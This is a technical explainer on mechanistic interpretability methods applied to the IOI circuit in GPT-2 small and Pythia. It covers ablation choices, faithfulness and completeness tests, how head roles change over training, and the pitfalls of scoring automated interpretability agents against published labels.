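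The choice of unit also affects the result. Oskin ranked components by attribution and counted how many were needed to reach 90% of their net total.

| Unit for attention | Components needed for 90% | Share that are attention |
|---|---|---|
| Single channels | 53 | 27% |
| Whole heads | 24 | 45% |

Both rows describe the same model and predictions. If ten channels of one head each contribute 0.1, they appear as ten small entries in the first row but as a single entry of 1.0 in the second, large enough to rank near the top. Attention therefore seems more important when we count heads, because the channels of each head are added together while the MLP neurons remain separate in both rows.

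For attention, heads are a safer unit than channels. We could mix a head's 64 channels among themselves, and adjust the output weights to match, without changing its OV matrix or anything the model does. This would change each channel's attribution but not the head's, so counts of channels depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

### What the replacement tests

The three usual replacements in an ablation are zero, an average, and the output from another prompt (resampling). They test different claims.

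Imagine a head that adds 2.0 to Mary's lead over John when Mary is the right answer, and 1.0 when John is. It has a constant preference for Mary of 1.5, and only 0.5 in either direction depends on the sentence. On a prompt where Mary is right, its direct effect depends heavily on the replacement:

| Replacement | What remains of its contribution | Drop in Mary's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.0 |
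| Average over both kinds of prompt | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Output from a prompt where John is right | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on anything the head writes, including output that never varies. Mean ablation tests only the part of that output that varies across the reference prompts. Resampling tests the difference between the head's outputs on two particular prompts. It can double an effect because it removes the evidence for one name and adds evidence for the other.

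The result of mean ablation depends on what the reference prompts have in common. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had averaged over IOI sentences instead, the average output would still have indicated that a name occurs twice, and heads that detect repetition might have looked less important than they are.

Resampling is noisier. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts each time. On average, these brought the ablated layer's direct effect close to zero, but the effect varied widely between individual replacements, so a single resampled run is weak evidence.

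The replacement also affects the LayerNorm scale. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the most direct effect. Zero ablation reduced the scale every time, mean ablation 98.75% of the time, and resampling 90.66%. A mean output is usually shorter than the outputs being averaged, because they partly cancel, whereas a resampled output has a normal length. For another head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing positively. Rushing and Nanda advise avoiding zero ablation or freezing LayerNorm, since an artificial internal state can produce effects that never occur in normal use.

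The choice of replacement matters less for some outcomes. When Oskin removed the same high-ranking components using each of the three replacements, the share of changed predictions differed by at most seven percentage points. These components made large contributions, and all three replacements removed most of each contribution. For a head that has a modest effect or writes a large constant, reporting results from at least two replacements is safer.

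### Measuring the damage

Single logits are especially misleading in GPT-2, where they are often large negative numbers before centring. Oskin found a typical value of −77.8 for the predicted token. Suppose its closest rival has −79.8 and an ablation makes the final scale 2% smaller. The two logits become about −79.4 and −81.4. The predicted token's logit has fallen by 1.6, but its lead over the rival has grown from 2.00 to 2.04.

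When a typical number of components was removed from GPT-2, the change in the raw logit and the change in its lead over the closest rival had opposite signs 39% of the time. In Oskin's own GPT-2-sized model, the figure was 3%.

Any large enough disturbance can lower a logit, so we also need to know what removing other components would do. One control ablates the same number of random heads from the same layers. Another compares the drop in the predicted token's logit with the average change in all the others. By that measure, removing Oskin's 16 components with the highest attributions affected the predicted token 5.1 times as much as the average other token. For the 16 with the largest activations, the ratio was 3.0, so the effect of removing them was less specific to the predicted token.

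### Reading the two results together

The table lists likely explanations for each combination of score and ablation effect. "Score" means a copy score or an attribution unless a row names one, and "effect" means the total effect on the logit difference. The rows for high scores also apply to suppressing heads, with the signs reversed.

| Score | Ablation effect | Likely readings | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
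| High | Large | The head writes the answer and the model relies on it; or the head has a high copy score but matters for another reason | Patch only the route to the logits and see whether most of the effect remains |
| High attribution | Small | Other heads take over; later components erase the output; LayerNorm enlarges what is left | Ablate likely backups together with the head; track the projection ratio through later layers; hold the final scale fixed |
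| High copy score, low attribution | Small | The head can copy names but attends elsewhere on this task; it is a backup | Check its attention, then ablate the name movers and compute its attribution again |
| Low | Large | The head steers other heads; it feeds later MLPs; it changes the final scale | Patch its routes into later queries, keys, values and MLPs; repeat the ablation with the scale fixed |
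| Low | Small | The head has no role on this task; it shares an indirect role with other heads; the ablation covered the wrong position | Ablate it at every position, then in groups with similar heads |
| High attribution | Opposite to the attribution | Later components overcorrect; the replacement creates an artificial state | Repeat with resampled outputs, and compare with random heads from the same layers |

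## From scores of heads to a claim about the circuit

Even if every label in the IOI circuit is right, GPT-2 small may not solve the task in the way the labels suggest. Heads outside the circuit might contribute to the answer, or the labelled heads might follow a different rule that gives the same answers on the sentences tested. Wang and colleagues state their proposed rule in three steps: find all the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs more than once, and output the remaining name. To test whether the model follows this rule, we have to run the circuit as a whole and try sentences on which the rule and the model might disagree.

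### Faithfulness

Wang and colleagues run the circuit alone by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with an average. The circuit includes each head only at certain token positions, so they replace the head's output at all other positions too. A duplicate token head, for example, keeps its real output only at the second "John".

A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model. With $F(M)$ for the model's mean logit difference and $F(C)$ for the circuit's, the test is whether

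$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. For the IOI circuit the gap is 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference.

This figure is weaker evidence for the circuit than it looks, because the circuit consists only of heads, but all of the model's MLPs keep running during the test. The test also compares averages, so a circuit that scored 6.0 on half the sentences and 0.2 on the other half would get the same result.

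A high score doesn't show that the circuit contains everything relevant either. Wang and colleagues also tested a circuit of 13 heads that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its gap was 0.1, so a circuit half the size does slightly better by this criterion.

### Completeness

Suppose a model has two separate pathways for a task, and either one alone can produce a logit difference of 3. A circuit with only the first pathway is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that pathway from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's logit difference falls to 0 while the model's stays at 3.

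The completeness criterion generalises this test. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, removing $K$ should affect the circuit and the model in the same way, so that

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

stays small. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, far too many to check. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads (such as all the name movers), and sets that they built up one head at a time with a greedy search for large gaps.

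The random sets and the classes gave small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit's recovery is also 87%, but this is a coincidence. The search covered few of the possible sets, so the worst gap may be larger. The simpler circuit did clearly worse than the full one on the random sets and the classes, but the two did about equally badly on the greedy sets.

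Most of the greedy sets mix heads from several classes, so it is hard to tell what the circuit is missing. One contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Part of the gap may come from components that become active only after the damage, as the backup heads do. Those components matter less to a claim about how the intact model does the task, but a gap of 3.09 rules out the claim that the circuit contains everything the model can use.

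### Minimality

A circuit could pass both tests simply by including the whole model, so the last criterion asks whether each head $v$ is needed. It is enough to find one set $K$ of other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. For head 8.10, an S-inhibition head, $K$ is the other three S-inhibition heads. Without those three the circuit scores 1.01, and removing 8.10 as well lowers this to 0.24. The change of 0.77 is 22% of the model's logit difference.

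Every head in the circuit reaches at least 1%, but that threshold is easy to meet when the researcher may choose a different $K$ for each head. Two of the backup heads only just pass, with a change from 0.45 to 0.41.

Because the formula takes an absolute value, a head can also pass by lowering the circuit's score. With 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing the third name mover, 9.6, raises the score from 1.91 to 2.11. The other heads may be compensating, but the result hardly shows that the circuit needs 9.6.

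The same table in the paper's appendix lists a score of 2.62 for the circuit with nothing removed. That would be 74% of the model's logit difference instead of 87%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

### Testing the connections

All three criteria test which heads belong to the circuit, but not the claimed connections between those heads, because every head in the circuit can still influence every later one, directly or through the MLPs.

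Variengien later tested the connections with causal scrubbing, which replaces whatever a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from other prompts. When he preserved only the direct interactions between the circuit's heads, the mean logit difference dropped to 0.83, or 22% of the original, and varied widely between sentences, with a reported spread of 64 percentage points. His best guess is that the published circuit is one of the best *small* sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many other paths matter and have no short description.

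The 87% and the 22% are compatible because the heads in the circuit are enough to do most of the task, but the arrows in the circuit diagram account for much less of it.

### Repeating both names

We can test the three-step rule on sentences in which both names occur twice, such as one with "Mary had a good day" inserted between the trip to the store and John's gift. Discarding all repeated names then leaves nothing to output. A model that followed the rule strictly would have no basis for choosing between the names, so its mean logit difference should be near zero and it should give the wrong name the higher logit about half the time.

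Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences like this. As a control, they used the same templates with John instead of Mary in the added sentence.

| Sentences | Mean logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| John occurs once more | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Mary occurs once more | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that repeating Mary's name, rather than adding a sentence, lowers the logit difference. This is good evidence that the model uses repetition to determine which name to avoid. But a logit difference of 1.23 still gives odds of about 3.4 to 1 for Mary, and the model ranks her name higher in more than three quarters of the sentences. Something other than the three-step rule must account for this.

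Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. They also observed that the S-inhibition heads attend to Mary's second appearance as well as John's, a pattern they couldn't have found by analysing ordinary IOI sentences.

### What the circuit does on these sentences

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani and colleagues (2024) studied the circuit itself on two such variants, DoubleIO and TripleIO. In one example, they add "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, and GPT-2 small still gives the right name with about 89% confidence. On both variants, the circuit alone performed better than the whole model.

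Doing better than the model here counts against the circuit's faithfulness, because a faithful circuit should share the model's difficulties. Nainani and colleagues call the behaviour behind this result "S2 hacking", and it is a by-product of the knockout. The definition of the circuit suggests how it arises. The circuit keeps the duplicate token heads only at John's second appearance, so the knockout replaces their output at Mary's second appearance with an average, which removes their signal there. The S-inhibition heads then receive a clear signal that John is a duplicate but little sign that Mary is one too, whereas in the whole model they receive both signals.

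The circuits found for the variants reuse all 26 of the original heads and add 10 or 20 connections. The set of heads therefore generalises much better than the rule meant to describe it. This fits with the overlap between the IOI and colour circuits in GPT-2 medium.

### A park called Mary

A forum post from August 2026, *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't*, uses prompts that repeat the correct name without mentioning the person again, such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". The control replaces "Mary Park" with a neutral name such as "Cedar Park". The experiment used 8 templates and 16 pairs of names, which makes 128 matched pairs of prompts.

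Repeating the name lowered the logit difference by 0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.84 between pairs. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.08 to 0.38, so the effect is probably real but small. Accuracy fell slightly from 95.4% to 94.5%. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, repeating Mary in a separate sentence lowered the logit difference by 2.32, about ten times as much.

The duplicate token heads did respond to "Mary Park", putting 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention from its "Mary" on the first "Mary". But the S-inhibition heads still attended mostly to John's second appearance, though two shifted noticeably towards the park. The name movers still attended mostly to Mary.

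This contradicts the three-step rule more than it contradicts the circuit. Under the rule, any repeated name should drop out. In the circuit, a repeated name drops out only if the S-inhibition heads pick up the signal that it is repeated, and here they mostly picked up John's. It is still unclear how these heads select a position, and Wang and colleagues list the heads' attention among the things they don't understand. The heads might respond to the subject of the final clause or to the most recent name.

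Repeating Mary may also have two opposing effects, because it marks her name as a duplicate but gives the name movers a second place to copy it from. Patching the duplicate token heads' output only at the park's name would isolate the first effect, but the post's author did no patching. Testing "John Park" as well would show whether a name inside a place name has much influence.

### Failures on ordinary sentences

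Prompts that fit the original templates can also break the rule. Another forum post, *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, tested GPT-2 small on all of the about 9 million prompts that the templates can produce when the repeated name comes first in the opening clause. The model ranked the wrong name higher in 1.348% of them. Wang and colleagues' 0.7% covers both name orders, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

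The model fails more often on some name pairs than others. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports that it gets a large portion of the sentences wrong when Lisa is the repeated name and Katie is the right answer, and that it also does badly with several other names in Katie's place. The three-step rule doesn't depend on which names are in the sentence. A mean logit difference of 3.56 can hide exceptions like these, so a circuit's faithfulness is worth measuring for each name pair as well as on average.

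### Scoring heads throughout training

Researchers usually label the heads of one finished model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the labels hold at other stages of training and in larger models. The paper uses the Pythia family of models, each with 154 checkpoints saved over 300 billion tokens of training. Its IOI analysis covers models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

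At each checkpoint they assigned roles with the tests below, most of which come from earlier papers.

| Role | Test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Copy score, with the name among the top five tokens | Above 10% |
| Copy suppression head | Share of the head's effect that survives when only copy suppression is left | Above 10% |
| S-inhibition head | Ablating its position signal lowers the logit difference through the name movers, lowers their attention to the right name and raises it to the wrong one | All three |
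| Induction head | Attention to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one | Above average |
| Duplicate token head | Attention to an earlier occurrence of the current token | Above average |

They also scored heads for attention to the previous token and for succession. They reimplemented the succession test because Gould and colleagues' code wasn't public. Their version requires the right successor to outrank every other possible answer in the dataset, not just those of the same kind.

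To be included in the IOI analysis, a head had to pass a 10% score threshold, and ablating it by path patching had to lower the logit difference. The second requirement matters because 10% is a very low threshold. In GPT-2 small, the average head has a copy score just under 20%, and many late heads keep more than half of their effect in the copy suppression test. If Pythia is similar, nearly any late head could pass the score threshold, and inclusion would depend mostly on the ablation. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but argue that using the same ones at every checkpoint keeps the checkpoints comparable. That is reasonable for studying change over time, but not for deciding what a particular head does.

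### Heads that lose their role

Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of all sizes, as or just before the models learned the task. But individual heads didn't always remain name movers. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became one after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Since the measure is the copy score, the change wasn't only in where the head attended.

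The model's performance didn't drop, because other heads took over. The same happened with successor heads, where head 5.9 lost the behaviour towards the end of training while head 11.0 gained it. Self-repair may help keep performance steady during such a change, though Tigges and colleagues didn't test this.

To find out whether the algorithm also changed, they measured three shares at each checkpoint:

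- the share of all heads' direct effect on the logit difference that comes from name movers and copy suppression heads
- the share of all heads' effect on the name movers that comes from S-inhibition heads
- the share of all heads' effect on the S-inhibition heads that comes from induction and duplicate token heads

Once the circuit had formed, all three stayed roughly level, the first above 70% and the others generally above 50%. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm persists even though the heads that carry it out change.

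The shares support a slightly weaker conclusion. Because Tigges and colleagues reassigned the roles at each checkpoint, a steady share means that heads of a given type keep contributing about as much as before. When the share is 50%, the other half of the effect at that stage comes from unlabelled heads, which could change what they do without affecting the share. The researchers also used only 70 ordinary IOI sentences, which can't distinguish the three-step rule from other rules that give the same answers.

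The circuit also differs between models. In Pythia-160m it has no duplicate token heads, while in the larger models it does. The copy suppression heads in GPT-2 small lower the right answer's logit, but in Pythia they help by lowering the wrong name's. Larger models also need more components for the same task (model size and circuit size correlate at 0.72 for IOI). Tigges and colleagues interpret this as more heads sharing each role, so a larger model's heads aren't necessarily more specialised.

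### What can carry over to another model

A claim about head 9.9 can't carry over to another model as it stands, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five things that could be the same in two models: what a component does, when it develops during training, where it is, how it interacts with other components, and what region of the weight space it occupies.

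Trott tested the second and third on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine versions of each of four small Pythia models, trained from different random initial weights. Strong attention to the previous token emerged after about 2 billion tokens in nearly all of them, but the layer where it was strongest varied considerably more than the timing. He measured only attention, and attending to the previous token is one of the simplest things a head can do, so name movers may be less consistent. Still, his results suggest that a general claim should state the function and timing ("a name mover forms by 8 billion tokens") and leave out the location.

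### Published labels as an answer key

Researchers can check new methods against the published labels for a circuit's heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used such labels to test an automated researcher built on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic. For each head or MLP in a known circuit, the system ran its own experiments with attention patterns, the logit lens and activation patching, then described the component's function. A second language model, GPT-5, matched each description to one of the published ones.

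The reference labels came from six published analyses, including those of IOI in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160m. The system agreed with these labels fairly often, but not consistently. A simpler version, which received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments, did about as well.

Haklay and colleagues then examined the disagreements and found that the answer key was sometimes doubtful. Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160m a previous-token head, but the automated researcher didn't consistently find that pattern. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. This is probably far above chance, so the label has some basis, but the head usually attends most to some other token. If the answer key contains only the label, a method that describes such a head more accurately can lose marks.

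Agreement with the key can also be misleading. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads and their functions from memory. Its list of duplicate token heads included 1.4 and 2.2, which the original paper doesn't put in that class, but the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads were all correct. During the experiments it never mentioned recognising the task. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

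To test how much the system relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled versions of them. Accuracy changed little while the shuffled share was low, but dropped substantially once it exceeded 70%. A system working purely from memory wouldn't have got worse, so the results evidently mattered. But accuracy could have held up at lower shares either because the system filled the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still visible. An unpublished circuit would be a better test, because the system couldn't have memorised it.

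Statistics designed by people have the same problem. A new copying measure may correctly rank heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 highly, but its designers almost certainly knew those heads' labels in advance, possibly while they were choosing its thresholds.

### Swapping heads instead of comparing labels

Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no labels. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's predictions change. They do this separately for the QK and OV matrices, and average the two changes to get a swap distance. Swapping two heads with the same function should make little difference, so a good grouping puts heads with small swap distances together. They measure this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are closer to their own group than to any other.

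| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Automated groups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Pythia-160m | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The published groups score clearly better than random ones, which is independent evidence that the labels reflect something real. But the best score, 0.21, is low, and for coloured objects the published groups barely separate. For IOI in Pythia-160m, the swap-based score was almost uncorrelated with agreement with the published groups (0.03, compared with 0.74 in GPT-2 small).

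Swap distances depend on how much each head affects the output, as well as on how much the heads' functions differ. Swapping two heads that hardly affect the output will change little even if their functions are completely different, so unimportant heads can look alike. Dividing each distance by the effect of ablating both heads could reduce this problem.
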